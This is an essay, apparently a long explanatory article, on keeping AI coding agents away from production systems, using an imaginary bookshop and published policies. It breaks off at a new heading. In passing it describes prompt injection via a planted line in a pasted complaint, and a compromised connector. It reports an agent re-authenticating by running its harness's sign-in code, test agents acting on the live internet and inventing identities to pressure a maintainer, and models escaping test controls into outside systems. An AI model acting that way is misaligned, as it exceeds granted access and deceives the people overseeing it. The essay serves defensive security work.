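# Keeping AI coding tools out of production systems: what isolation means and where it fails

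## Coding agents, production systems and the path between them

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. Production means the live systems that serve real users, along with their data, configuration and backups. Many organisations let coding agents write software but say the agents have no access to production. Some call this separation an "air gap", a term from network security that people now use loosely.

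The code a coding agent writes has to reach production to be useful. The organisation wants it to get there by a route on which people decide what goes through, and it wants the agent to have no way of acting on the live systems by itself. Isolation therefore depends on which machines, accounts and automatic steps make up the route. Engineers built most of it before coding agents existed, to get code to users quickly.

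### The model, the program around it and the session

People use "the AI" to mean the model, the program around it, or a session. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text; on its own it cannot open a file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, calls the program around the model the "agentic harness". The harness gives the model access to tools such as files and a command line, prompts the user for permission where the settings require it, and runs the loop between the model and its tools. A session is one conversation inside the harness, tied to a folder on a particular machine. The most important detail for production is that the session runs under someone's account.

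A coding agent works in a loop. The harness sends the user's request to the model, the model replies with a tool call ("run the tests"), the harness runs the tests and returns the output, and the model replies with the next call. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent fixes a failing test by running the tests, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, editing them and running the tests again. The agent can run the same commands as the person who started it: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The harness copies each file before the agent edits it, so the user can undo the edit. It keeps no such copy of a remote database or a deployment, and Anthropic relies on the permission settings to control actions that affect them.

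Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the system around the model often matters as much as the model itself. He is writing about how capable agents are, but the point is stronger for access. A model in a chat window can at worst give bad advice about a server, while the same model may be able to delete the server if it runs in a terminal where an engineer has signed in to the company's cloud account.

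Product names hide this difference. GitHub, a company that hosts code, launched Copilot in 2021 as an autocomplete tool, and the name now covers several tools. GitHub lists inline suggestions, which a programmer accepts or ignores while typing; a chat that answers questions; AI code review; an "agent mode" in the editor that picks the files to change, proposes terminal commands and keeps going until the task is done; and a cloud agent, also called Copilot coding agent, that takes a written task and returns a finished proposal for review. The claim "We use Copilot, but it can't touch production" is almost trivially true of inline suggestions, but whether it is true of agent mode depends on the machine it runs on and the account it uses.

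### One new column, from request to live server

Customers of an imaginary online bookshop want to leave a note for the courier. To store these notes, the orders table in the shop's database needs a new column. The shop's site runs on Django, a common framework for building websites. The shop keeps its code on GitHub and rents its servers from a cloud provider.

A developer asks the agent on her laptop to add the field. The agent edits the file that describes an order, then runs a Django command that compares the new description with the old one and writes a migration file. This file is a short program that adds the column to a database. Django's *Migrations* recommends making it once, on the development machine, then running the same file on colleagues' machines, staging and eventually production. A second command, "migrate", applies the file to the database named in the project's settings.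 On the laptop, that is a practice database of made-up orders. If the settings named the live database, the same command would change the live shop before any colleague had seen the migration.

At this stage the agent acts with the developer's own credentials, meaning the passwords, keys, tokens and signed-in sessions that let their holder act on a system. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists source code, credentials, access to personal data and software signing keys among the typical contents of a developer's workstation. It advises against trusting workstations as part of the build process.

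The developer, or the agent on her behalf, then saves the change to a branch, a parallel line of the code that leaves the main version unchanged, and pushes the branch from the laptop to GitHub with a token or key that has write access to the repository. One of them then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. GitHub's cloud agent has much less access at this step. It can push to only one branch and cannot directly use Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. GitHub records the agent as the author of its commits and the person who requested the work as co-author.

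The pull request starts the deployment pipeline (usually called CI/CD), the automated steps that build, test and release code. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository defines these steps, and a machine called a runner executes them. An agent that can edit the shop's code can therefore also propose changes to the pipeline. Testing the agent's code also means executing it on the runner, which may hold tokens and secrets.

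GitHub treats its cloud agent like an outside contributor. By default, no workflow runs on the agent's code until a person with write access approves it. This slows work down, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to skip the approval step, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. GitHub warns that unreviewed AI code may then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. The default covers only GitHub's own agent. An agent on a developer's laptop pushes code under the developer's name, so the pipeline treats the push as the developer's.

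Now a colleague reads the change. He signs in with his own account, sees that the migration adds a column and removes nothing, and approves. Chandramouli and colleagues expect any mature process to include review by a second person, and GitHub can be set to block every merge that lacks the required approvals. GitHub also stops the person who assigned its cloud agent a task from approving the result, since otherwise one person could both request and approve a change. This review can serve as a gate, meaning a point that a change cannot pass without a decision the agent can neither make nor alter. If the agent can use the colleague's account or edit the rule that requires his approval, the review no longer serves as a gate.

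AI tools are also used to review code. Rao's *AI in the Pipeline* (2025) describes placing a language model between the automated tests and the human reviewer on the platform he works on. The model flagged an imported library as unused although the code used it a few lines later, and it drafted release notes announcing the removal of a function that still existed. The pipeline's running time rose from about 8 minutes to between 18 and 22, and reviewers felt obliged to fix whatever the model flagged. Rao kept the tool but moved it off the critical path and labelled its unconfirmed comments as advisory. This is one engineer's experience with 2025 models, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes. Rao's distinction between advice and approval applies even if they do, because an AI reviewer's approval replaces a human's decision when the merge rule accepts it, while its comments only inform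 that decision.

The next step is the merge, which adds the branch's changes to the main version. Either a person with write access merges them, or the team sets up software to do it automatically once certain conditions are met, such as passing tests and one approval. GitHub's cloud agent cannot approve or merge changes. Whether an agent on a laptop can do so depends on the developer's token and the repository's rules.

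The merge triggers the next job, in which a runner builds the new version into a package and stores it, using a credential that can write to the package store. Anyone who holds that credential can replace what the shop later installs, so it deserves careful protection. This job doesn't require an AI tool but can include one, since tools such as Claude Code also run inside pipelines.

The package goes from the store to staging, a copy of the live system for testing before release. The pipeline installs it with a credential for the staging servers and runs the migration on the staging database. An agent might then read the logs and report errors. According to Django's documentation, the migration will do in production exactly what it did in staging "under the same circumstances", but the circumstances often differ. The bookshop's staging database has two hundred orders, while the live one has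 four million. In MySQL, a widely used database, some changes to a table lock it for longer when it has more rows, so a step that took an instant in staging could freeze the live checkout.

The last step reaches the live server and needs a production secret, meaning a credential that can read production data, read another production secret, or change production. GitHub calls each deployment target an "environment" and lets a team attach rules and secrets to it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers for production, and the job cannot read the production secrets until one of them approves. Another setting stops people from approving deployments they started. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the team turns that off, so an agent running in an administrator's session might be able to bypass them too.

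The older kind of secret is a key that the team creates at the cloud provider and copies to GitHub. It stays valid until somebody replaces it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes a newer kind. When the job starts, GitHub issues a signed statement of which repository, branch and environment the job belongs to. The cloud provider checks the statement against conditions the team set beforehand and returns an access token that works only for this job. This leaves no long-lived key for an agent to find. But any code running in the job can use the token while it lasts, including agent-written code that a tired reviewer approved.

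Once it has the token, the pipeline runs the migration on the live database and starts the new version of the site, and customers can leave notes for the courier. If something goes wrong, the team can reverse the migration, but this deletes any notes customers have already left. Some migrations cannot be reversed. For example, Django will not reverse one that deleted a table with a raw database command, so the team then needs a backup.

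Changes to servers and their settings take the same route as application code. Suppose the notes need more storage. The shop describes its servers, networks and databases in text files, and a program uses those files to create or change the real ones. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and Terraform is a common tool for it. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* explains that the files state the desired end result, the "plan" command previews the changes needed to reach it, and the "apply" command makes them. Server configuration, the settings that running software reads, such as which database to use and how much memory to take, is often kept in similar files. An agent can edit all of these files as easily as any other text. A promise that agents "cannot touch infrastructure" could mean that they may not edit these files, or only that they cannot run "apply"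 with a credential the cloud provider accepts. Under the second meaning, an agent can still write the change, but people decide whether to apply it.

### Why keep the agent away from production

The plainest reason to keep agents out of production is that they make mistakes. In an invented case, the bookshop's developer asks the agent to clear out the test orders. A settings file on her laptop still names the live database, left over from an emergency repair months ago, and the agent deletes four million real orders. A person could make the same mistake, and there have long been rules to prevent it. Chandramouli and colleagues, who don't mention agents, recommend an isolated pipeline environment and separate, elevated credentials for deployment. An agent adds to the risk because it may take dozens of actions in a row while the developer is looking elsewhere.

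An agent may also do something harmful because it treats words in the material it reads as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. The model receives both the user's request and the contents of a file as text, and it has no infallible way to tell an instruction from a quotation. Anthropic gives the example of unusual instructions in a project's README file, the page that introduces the code. Suppose a support worker at the bookshop pastes a customer complaint into a task for the agent, and one line of the complaint asks any AI system to include the shop's database password in its answer. GitHub strips hidden text from what its cloud agent reads and never shows it comments by people without write access. Neither measure would catch this complaint, because the line is visible and the task comes from a colleague. Anthropic trains its models to resist such instructions but still recommends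 limits outside the model, such as keeping credentials beyond the boundary within which the agent runs, so that it has no password to reveal.

The remaining reason is that attackers can compromise the harness, however the model behaves. A harness is ordinary software with updates, extensions and connectors, which are programs that give an agent access to an outside service, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Chandramouli and colleagues name development tools and build pipelines among the targets of attackers, who can use stolen credentials to get from one system into the next. In a last invented case, the bookshop's agent uses a small connector to read the team's calendar, and a thief takes over the account of the volunteer who maintains the connector. The next update copies every cloud key it finds on the developer's laptop. Keeping production keys off the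 laptop would have protected them. A more careful developer or a better model would not have helped, because the developer asked for nothing dangerous and the model did nothing wrong.

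## What an air gap can mean for a tool that writes the code

"Air gap" had a strict meaning long before coding agents existed. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and no automated logical one, so data crosses only when a person moves it. In its example, somebody carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) copied this definition into its glossary. NIST's *Glossary* includes the committee's terms, though NIST warns readers not to treat its collected definitions as "official" or "preferred".

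Specialists disagree about how strict the definition of an air gap should be. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group that sets rules for the issuers of website certificates, discussed adding wireless links to the definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that crossing an air gap should take physical manipulation that leaves evidence, such as a cable where none should be. He worried that people would treat a purely logical separation as the absence of a wireless link. Coding agents almost never meet his standard, because the developer's laptop and the live server are usually both on the internet and only software settings keep them apart.

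Shirey's definition allows data to cross, as long as a person controls the crossing. NIST's *logical perimeter* entry uses "air gap" for the human check itself, the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews what comes out of a system. This meaning suits a coding agent better, since the agent's output has to reach production. NIST has a separate entry for a "guard", a computer trusted to pass data between systems with different security policies. Software that merges an agent's code once the tests pass is closer to a guard than to an air gap.

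### Three claims that sound alike

Companies use the phrase, or claims much like it, for at least three arrangements. Any of them can hold while the others fail.

An air gap can mean that an AI tool runs offline to protect source code. GitLab, a company that hosts code and runs deployment pipelines, explains how to install its agent platform on a network without internet access. An administrator downloads the software and the model on a connected machine and transfers them by hand. The model in GitLab's example takes up about 48 GB. The benefit is privacy, because GitLab says requests to its self-hosted models stay inside the customer's network. But this setup doesn't separate the agent from production. If the live servers are on the same internal network, an offline agent may have a more direct route to them than an agent in an outside cloud.

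Another arrangement is a network barrier between the tool and production. In VirtusLab's *Network isolation*, a guide from a software consultancy, the agent's environment blocks every outgoing connection except those on a list, which includes the code host, the package registries, the pipeline's interface and staging. VirtusLab wants the infrastructure to enforce this, because an agent that has only been told to avoid production can still connect to it by mistake. The barrier stops direct connections to production, but the code host and the pipeline's interface both still lead there through the deployment pipeline. VirtusLab also warns that an agent more often escapes by writing a file that a trusted program outside the barrier later reads and acts on, and rarely by breaking through the network.

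The remaining arrangement is a tool that has no authority over production. Freelock, a company that builds and maintains websites, states in its *AI Use Policy*: "We do not use AI to run websites or manage production environments." AI may help build the tools that staff use on live systems, but it may not use those tools there on its own. Anthropic similarly recommends that agents in pipelines get no way to push to the main branch and no production credentials by default. This is probably what most people mean when they say an AI tool can't touch production. It is also the hardest of the claims to check, because a tool can have authority that nobody gave it directly.

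### Isolation as reachability

A workable definition of isolation has to count indirect authority. An agent is fully isolated from production if nothing it can reach lets it read or change production. It can reach anything it can obtain or use in any number of steps, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Computer scientists have long distinguished a program's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is what it can cause, including through other programs. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both and distinguishes current limits from eventual ones. An agent with no permission to open the live database may still have considerable authority over it.

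To find out what an agent can reach, start with a list of what it has: the files it can read, its environment variables (values that a terminal passes to the programs it starts, sometimes including passwords), the sessions it can use and the network addresses it can contact. Then ask what the items on the list unlock, and add that. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new. If R₀ is the starting list and U(R) is everything that the items in R unlock, alone or together, each pass computes

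Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ U(Rₙ)

and the procedure stops when Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ. The function takes the whole list because some items work only in combination, such as a username in one file and a password in another. With a finite number of things to find, the procedure must end, even if two items unlock each other. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same kind of repeated expansion to find everything that an add-on for an agent depends on, and records what it has already visited so that loops don't run forever.

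The final list needs a test for what counts as dangerous, and the *Generative AI Usage Policy* from the University of Cambridge's UIS DevOps team, last reviewed in October 2026, provides one. The test is whether the list contains a production secret, by the team's definition given earlier. That definition is recursive because it includes a credential even if all it can do is read another production secret, so it also catches credentials that look harmless.

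The team's own example is a GitLab token whose owner can read a production project's pipeline variables, the stored values that a pipeline passes to its jobs. Suppose the imaginary bookshop keeps its code on GitLab, and the developer has a token on her laptop for pushing code. The list then grows like this:

| Pass | What the agent can newly reach | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The project's files, the internet and a GitLab token in a settings file | The agent runs under the developer's account |
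| 1 | The shop's repositories and its pipeline variables | The token |
| 2 | A deployment key | The pipeline variables |
| 3 | The live servers, the orders database and a password for the backups | The deployment key |
| 4 | The backups | The backup password |
| 5 | Nothing | |

Working backwards from production with Cambridge's definition gives the same answer. The deployment key can change production, so it is a production secret. The token can read the deployment key, so it is one too, and so is any password manager session that can read the token. The developer thinks of the token as "the token for pushing code", and that is what she uses it for. She could replace it with a token for an account that cannot read the variables, and the list would stop at the repositories.

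"Obtain or use" matters because an agent can use a credential it never sees. UIS DevOps mentions a sandbox product that keeps a key outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent cannot leak the key, but it can do everything the key allows, so the team still counts a production key used this way as one the agent can use. "Whether or not anyone intended it" covers cases like one Microsoft describes, in which an agent's access token expired. The agent found the sign-in procedure in its own harness's source code, which nobody had listed as a way to get access, and ran it.

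A list can also go out of date. An agent that creates a new cloud resource may gain the ability to do whatever that resource can do, so *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats each new resource as a change to the agent's authority that needs its own check. Old permissions can stay on the list too, such as a key lent to the agent for an emergency months earlier. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes that a coding agent should lose temporary authority as soon as the reason for it ends, and implements this in PORTICO, a program that checks the agent's tool calls.

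Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in operating systems* (1976) that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether a user could ever acquire a particular right, though algorithms exist for restricted cases. So the procedure above works on a fixed list of accounts, keys and rights, but it becomes less reliable the more freely an agent can create new ones. In most companies, I expect the first problem will be that nobody knows everything the deployment key gives access to.

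### Why full isolation is impossible

The developer has now replaced her token, and the agent can reach no production secret. It can still write the shop's code. Whether that leaves it isolated depends on a short argument:

1. The organisation deploys code that the agent wrote.
2. Deployed code acts with the live system's authority.
3. What the code does there depends on what the agent wrote.
4. Full isolation would mean that the agent has no way of affecting production.

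If all of these are true, an organisation that deploys AI-written code does not have full isolation.

A company can choose to make the first premise false by using agents only for prototypes that it throws away, and the argument then doesn't apply to it. The second is hard to deny, since the bookshop's order page is useless unless the code behind it reads and writes real orders. The third is true to varying degrees. An agent that picks a button's colour from a list of five has very little influence, while one that writes a database migration has a lot. A reviewer can reject or rewrite the migration, but the agent still determines what any line she accepts will do.

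The fourth premise is the most debatable, because influence is different from access. The agent that wrote last week's migration cannot log in to the live database today, see what happened and try something else. Removing live control matters a great deal, because an agent without it can't take thirty actions in a row on the real orders table. But a bad migration can still delete the orders in a single run. An organisation's claim that "our agents have no live control of production" may well be true, but it is weaker than the claim that they cannot affect production.

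Human-written code carries outside influence too, because programmers install libraries written by strangers, copy answers from websites and hire contractors. Another objection is that the argument therefore proves too much, since nobody concludes that these strangers have access to the company's servers. I think the parallel is right, but the argument still holds, because a company that installs a stranger's library isn't isolated from the stranger either. That is why careful companies check what they install. The argument gives no reason to treat AI-written code as uniquely dangerous. A reason would have to come from something else, such as how much code agents produce or how easily a malicious file can redirect them.

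Since a path from the agent to production has to exist, the most an organisation can claim is that every such path passes through a gate. Mapping who can reach what is not enough to establish this. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticise analyses that look only at the arrangement of access rights, because they wrongly "proved" that some systems could not enforce basic security policies. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) likewise treats reachability between agents as a cautious first screen, because influence may never pass along a potential path. It then checks separately whether one agent's power to approve can release something that another agent has access to. If a reviewing agent can approve what a coding agent proposes, the approval is not a gate, even though neither agent can approve its own work.

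Even when a gate meets the definition, an agent can still try to influence the person who makes the decision. VirtusLab recounts an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026. In 10 of 122 test runs of a cyber challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the attempt by looking properly, but a gate guarantees only that someone has the chance to review a change, not that they will do it carefully.

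### Hard cases

Freelock gives AI tools its clients' server logs. The tools find the pattern of an attack and draft firewall rules, which a person reviews and deploys. The logs are production data because they record what real visitors did, so a credential that reads them from the live system is a production secret even if it can't change anything. Qovery, which has a commercial interest because it sells a deployment platform, argues that even read-only access is unsafe because customer data ends up in the model's input, the agent's own logs and the test files it writes. Server logs also contain text sent by attackers, which makes them a likely place for prompt injection. Freelock's claim that AI does not manage production still holds, but it would be false to claim that its AI tools see no production data. Having a person export a short extract would keep the credential away from the agent,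 but the agent would still be reading live data.

An agent on staging passes the test only if the data is synthetic or public and the accounts behind it are separate from production's. VirtusLab includes staging among the places an agent may contact, but many teams fill it by restoring a copy of the live database, because invented data lacks the strange cases that real customers produce. UIS DevOps treats the credentials for such a copy exactly like production secrets if the original holds personal data, confidential information or stored secrets. It says, "A copy of that data is as sensitive as the original." The copy may also lead back to production. If the bookshop's database stores a working token for its payment provider, the staging copy does too, and the next pass of the procedure adds the provider to the list. The same goes for a staging site that shares the live site's email account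 and can write to real customers.

Infrastructure files that a human applies can pass too. The agent edits a Terraform file, and a person reads the preview of the changes and applies them with a credential that the agent cannot reach. This is a gate only if she applies the changes she read. If the agent can edit the file after the preview, she may apply a change she never approved. Terraform can prevent this by saving the previewed plan and applying exactly that, as long as the agent cannot replace the saved plan. The preview usually needs a credential that can read the live settings, so an agent that runs its own previews usually holds a production secret.

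The oddest case is a command that a person copies from a chat. If the bookshop's site is down at two in the morning, an engineer might describe the fault to a chatbot, copy the command it suggests and paste it into a terminal on the live server. The chatbot has no credentials and no connection to the server. A person moves the data by hand, as in Shirey's disk example, so the arrangement meets the part of the strict definition that concerns human control. Yet the model's text runs on production within seconds, with an administrator's rights, and no colleague or test checks it first. A migration that the agent wrote in a repository would face more checks. The definition is right to count this path as gated, because the engineer can decline to paste the command, but the gate is useful only if the engineer understands the command.

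### Five statements to replace one

"Our AI has no access to production" could mean almost any of the arrangements above. An organisation that wants others to be able to check its claim could say this instead:

1. No production secret is reachable from any place where an agent runs. To test this, somebody works through the list, pass by pass, on a real developer's laptop and on a real runner, and does so again whenever accounts or permissions change.

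2. Connections from the agent's environment to production fail. VirtusLab's method is to try them from inside the agent's container, against several production addresses, and to repeat the audit every quarter.

3. Agents read no production data, including copies of it. The check is to trace where each staging database, log extract and test file came from. UIS DevOps tells its staff to assume that data is sensitive when they aren't certain what it contains.

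4. Every change that an agent writes, including changes to infrastructure files and to the pipeline itself, waits for the decision of a named person before it takes effect in production. A tester uses the agent's own account to try to release a harmless change without approval, then to edit the rule that requires approval. Both attempts should fail.

5. Nobody runs a command from an AI tool directly on a live system without a second person's approval. An auditor can compare the commands in the live servers' access records with the list of approved changes, and ask the engineers where any unmatched command came from.

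## Where organisations draw the line

Few organisations publish rules that an outsider could test, and the most firmly worded rules aren't always the strictest. Five sets of rules show the range. Freelock, a web company, and UIS DevOps, the University of Cambridge's software team, wrote policies for their own work. Anthropic and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, both sell coding agents (Claude Code and Kiro) and wrote advice for customers, which AWS published in *Balancing speed and safety*. The fifth set, which Reuters attributes to unnamed sources in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), covers how several American banks restrict their own agents.

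The table runs from strictest to loosest, judged by how much the AI may do to live systems.

| Whose rule | May read | May write | May approve | May run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIS DevOps | Code, and synthetic or public data | Code, documents and configuration | Nothing | Tests, but nothing that uses a production secret |
| Freelock | Code and clients' server logs | Code, management tools and draft firewall rules | Clear-cut comments on websites | No management tool on a live system by itself |
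| Anthropic | Code, build logs and error rates of live releases | Code and proposed releases | Nothing in production | Production releases that a named person has authorised, and rollbacks without asking |
| AWS | Whatever each connector's credential allows | Code, including infrastructure files | Possibly low-risk changes, as tools mature | Actions through connectors, with human approval for irreversible ones |
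| US banks, per Reuters | Permitted systems, but not passwords | Not reported | Not reported | Business tasks, for a limited time and away from critical systems |

The banks come last because their agents already work in areas such as payments, although the banks are now tightening their rules.

### Barring the AI or barring the credential

Freelock keeps AI from managing production because it regards AI systems as "untrusted users". Outsiders can manipulate them, they make confident mistakes, and a wrong action on a live site can do severe damage. The company wants even a successful prompt injection to accomplish very little. Freelock says having the AI draft firewall rules and a person deploy them works better than either alone, because the AI reads logs much faster than a person.

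Freelock's rule bars AI from using its management tools "autonomously" on production, which might still allow an engineer to approve each of an agent's commands on a live server. AI also moderates comments on some live websites, where it approves the clear cases and holds doubtful ones for a person. Freelock defends this role as narrow and says the AI never permanently removes a comment by itself. The defence is reasonable, since publishing a bad comment does far less harm than misconfiguring a server, but it means Freelock lets AI act in production when the action is small enough.

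UIS DevOps bases its rule on credentials instead. Its developers may use Claude Code and GitLab's agent under Cambridge's licences, and the agents may run a project's tests, but they must not have access to any production secret. That rules out even a credential for fetching the kind of logs Freelock's AI reads, so Cambridge comes above Freelock in the table.

The team reasons that staff should treat any credential an agent can reach as already disclosed. An agent that reads a malicious web page while holding a password may send it out. The university's contract with the AI vendor doesn't prevent this, because it governs what the vendor does with the university's data, not what the agent does with a password. If an agent gains access to a real secret, staff must replace it immediately and report a security incident.

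Under the Cambridge policy, code written by an agent can still reach production. The person who ran the agent must review its changes before asking a colleague to, and an AI review never replaces human approval. The code then goes through the same pipeline as everyone else's. The policy adds no separate decision between the merge and deployment, so a harmful migration that both reviewers miss could still run on real data.

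### Letting the agent prepare the release

Anthropic goes further and proposes letting the agent that wrote and tested a change also ship it. Its playbook gives the agent tools to release a version, report the error rate and roll back to the previous version. In development, the agent may release freely. In staging, an engineer approves the release, or the earlier approval of the merge counts as permission. In production, the agent prepares the release and a named release manager authorises it through a change ticket.

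Anthropic's reason is mainly speed. A conventional pipeline stops until a person steps in whenever something needs judgement, such as working out why a build broke. People also carry out deployments and rollbacks under pressure, following written instructions. Anthropic still wants the gates in place before automation sends anything through them.

The production gate's one exception lets the agent roll back a live release without asking. Anthropic treats the rollback as a procedure the organisation approved in advance and rehearsed in staging. This could be what the imaginary bookshop wants when its checkout breaks at three in the morning. But a rollback still changes production, and if the shop's rollback also reverses the database migration, the agent deletes every courier note customers have left since the release.

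The rollback tool also needs a token that the production deployment service accepts, and by Cambridge's definition that token is a production secret. So an organisation can't both follow UIS DevOps and use Anthropic's production tier. It has to decide whether having an agent that can repair the live site at night justifies the risk of giving the rollback tool a credential that can change the site.

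AWS is more concerned with the volume of changes, since a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. It recommends two human approvals, one after the security scans and another before deployment to production. But it doesn't want people to approve every change, because reviewers who have to do so start approving by reflex. It suggests that automated checks alone might be enough for many low-risk changes, and that software might approve some of them entirely as the tools mature.

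AWS leaves each organisation to decide what counts as low risk, which is hard to judge. The bookshop's new column might freeze the checkout on a table of four million orders, even though it removes nothing and takes only a few lines of code. A rule based on the number of changed lines would let this change through. If an AI sorts the changes instead, it decides which ones people see, so the gate no longer meets the definition given earlier.

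Both companies have rules that let agents do more, and both benefit when customers trust agents with more work. Even so, their concern about reflexive approval is serious, because someone who approves sixty changes in a morning probably hasn't read them all. AWS also admits that human reviewers miss things, and it wants their approval in addition to automated checks that give the same result every time.

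### The banks after the Hugging Face incident

The banks were reacting to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The models exploited software vulnerabilities to enter outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI said these models had fewer safeguards than its public products.

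Four sources told Reuters in November that banks now limit what their internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said that banks restrict the agents' credentials and keep test environments apart from the systems used for daily banking. One described limits on how long an agent can keep working. The report as published in the Hindustan Times adds that banks are studying how to notice when an agent starts using an employee's credentials, and are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems.

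According to a single source, these banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews because shutting down an agent could disrupt that work. This suggests the banks already rely on agents a good deal. If agents help with fraud detection, the "critical systems" they are separated from can't include everything customers depend on.

The report doesn't name the banks or define a critical system. It covers agents across the whole business and doesn't single out those that write code. A bank could therefore keep an agent away from its payment system but still deploy code there that the agent wrote. The sources said no bank had suffered an incident of this kind, so the measures are precautions. Some strengthen controls that existed before July.

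### Rules that configuration enforces

Suppose the bookshop adopts the rule that agents never deploy to production. If the rule depends on staff following it, someone can break it by accident. For example, a developer who signed in to the live cloud account that morning asks her agent to "get this finished", and the agent uses the open session to deploy. Configuration can enforce the rule by denying her account permission to deploy, so the agent's attempt would fail.

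Anthropic describes this kind of enforcement in the most detail. In its production setup, the release tool is not on the list of tools the agent may use without asking. A hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call, can allow a release once the manager has authorised it. If the hook crashes, the release has no approval and the harness blocks it, which is called failing closed. If the list permitted releases and the hook only blocked unauthorised ones, a crash could let every release through.

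Anthropic also sets up a separate deployment server for each environment. The harness's permission rules can name a server and a tool, but not the values passed to the tool, so with a single server the rules could not allow staging releases while blocking production ones. The job that releases to staging has only the staging token, so the production server will reject it even if somebody writes its permission list badly.

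The UIS DevOps policy relies partly on isolation and partly on developers being careful. An agent cannot leak a key that isn't on the machine, but each developer has to keep the key off it. Developers also have to pay attention while an agent is working, because a task that requires stored passwords can trigger the same password manager prompt they see every day. The team tells staff never to approve a prompt they didn't trigger, but someone who does so out of habit gives the agent access.

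Freelock mentions guardrails and limited access but doesn't describe what would stop an engineer's agent from using a production key, so readers have to trust that the company enforces its public rule. The *AI Policy* of CreeperHost, a game server host, is more specific. The company's customer assistant can't run arbitrary console commands or change administrator passwords. It can prepare service changes only from a fixed list, and the customer must confirm them. When a confirmation needs checking, two different models compare it with the request, and the system blocks the action if either model finds a mismatch or returns no answer.

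Such a list is much easier to write for a support assistant than for a coding agent, which is useful largely because it can run almost any command. CreeperHost's policy is also the company's own description of its system, and a customer would have to attempt a forbidden action to confirm that the block works.

A rule written into the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. AWS recommends a file of security requirements that the agent reads at the start of each session, but warns that the file only makes safe output more likely. A source quoted by the Hindustan Times said the Hugging Face incident showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

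### What governments advise

The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants, written for its own developers and updated in December 2025, contains the most direct official statement on production, in a heading that reads "Direct access and deployment to production carries unacceptable risk." Under the guidance, whoever owns the risk should insulate production from changes in development environments. Production secrets should stay separate, and at least one human colleague should review every merge into the main branch. The review requirement is stricter than AWS's because it makes no exception for low-risk changes.

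The government's reason is largely the risk of leaks. A coding assistant may send everything open in a developer's workspace to its provider, so a team that develops and deploys a service from the same environment might also send production secrets. The government also warns that banning or delaying the tools leads staff to use unapproved ones. But its guidance mostly covers code completion and chat, and the models it names include StarCoder2 and GPT-4, so it offers little help with an agent that runs commands for an hour by itself.

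Guidance on AI agents is broader and does not ban production access outright. The main document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

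The agencies let each organisation decide whether a deployment counts as low risk, but say it should rate each action by its likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse it. They say the people who design or operate the system must decide when an action needs human approval, and must not delegate that choice to the agent. High-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, need approval beforehand.

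One of their invented scenarios shows why they emphasise permissions. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A better-worded staff policy would not have helped, since the insider meant to break it.

Most of the rules in the table can be interpreted to fit this guidance. AWS's automatic approvals fit if people define the low-risk category. Anthropic's rollback arguably fits too, because the organisation approved it in advance, though a rollback that deletes customer data is hard to call low risk. The agencies also expect the limits to change. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.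 On 11 August, it also told individuals to avoid giving agents broad access (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the co-authors, separately warned in March 2026 that AI-written code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was more hopeful in a speech that coincided with the warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that he urged security professionals to seize the opportunity, provided that safeguards develop quickly. These remarks concern the quality of the code more than the agent's access, but the centre's guidance on using AI to find software vulnerabilities lists production access among the risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to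 detect software vulnerabilities*.

Only the trade press recommends a plain ban. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* recommends restricting agents to development and test environments and prohibiting direct access to production.

### What developers say they would allow

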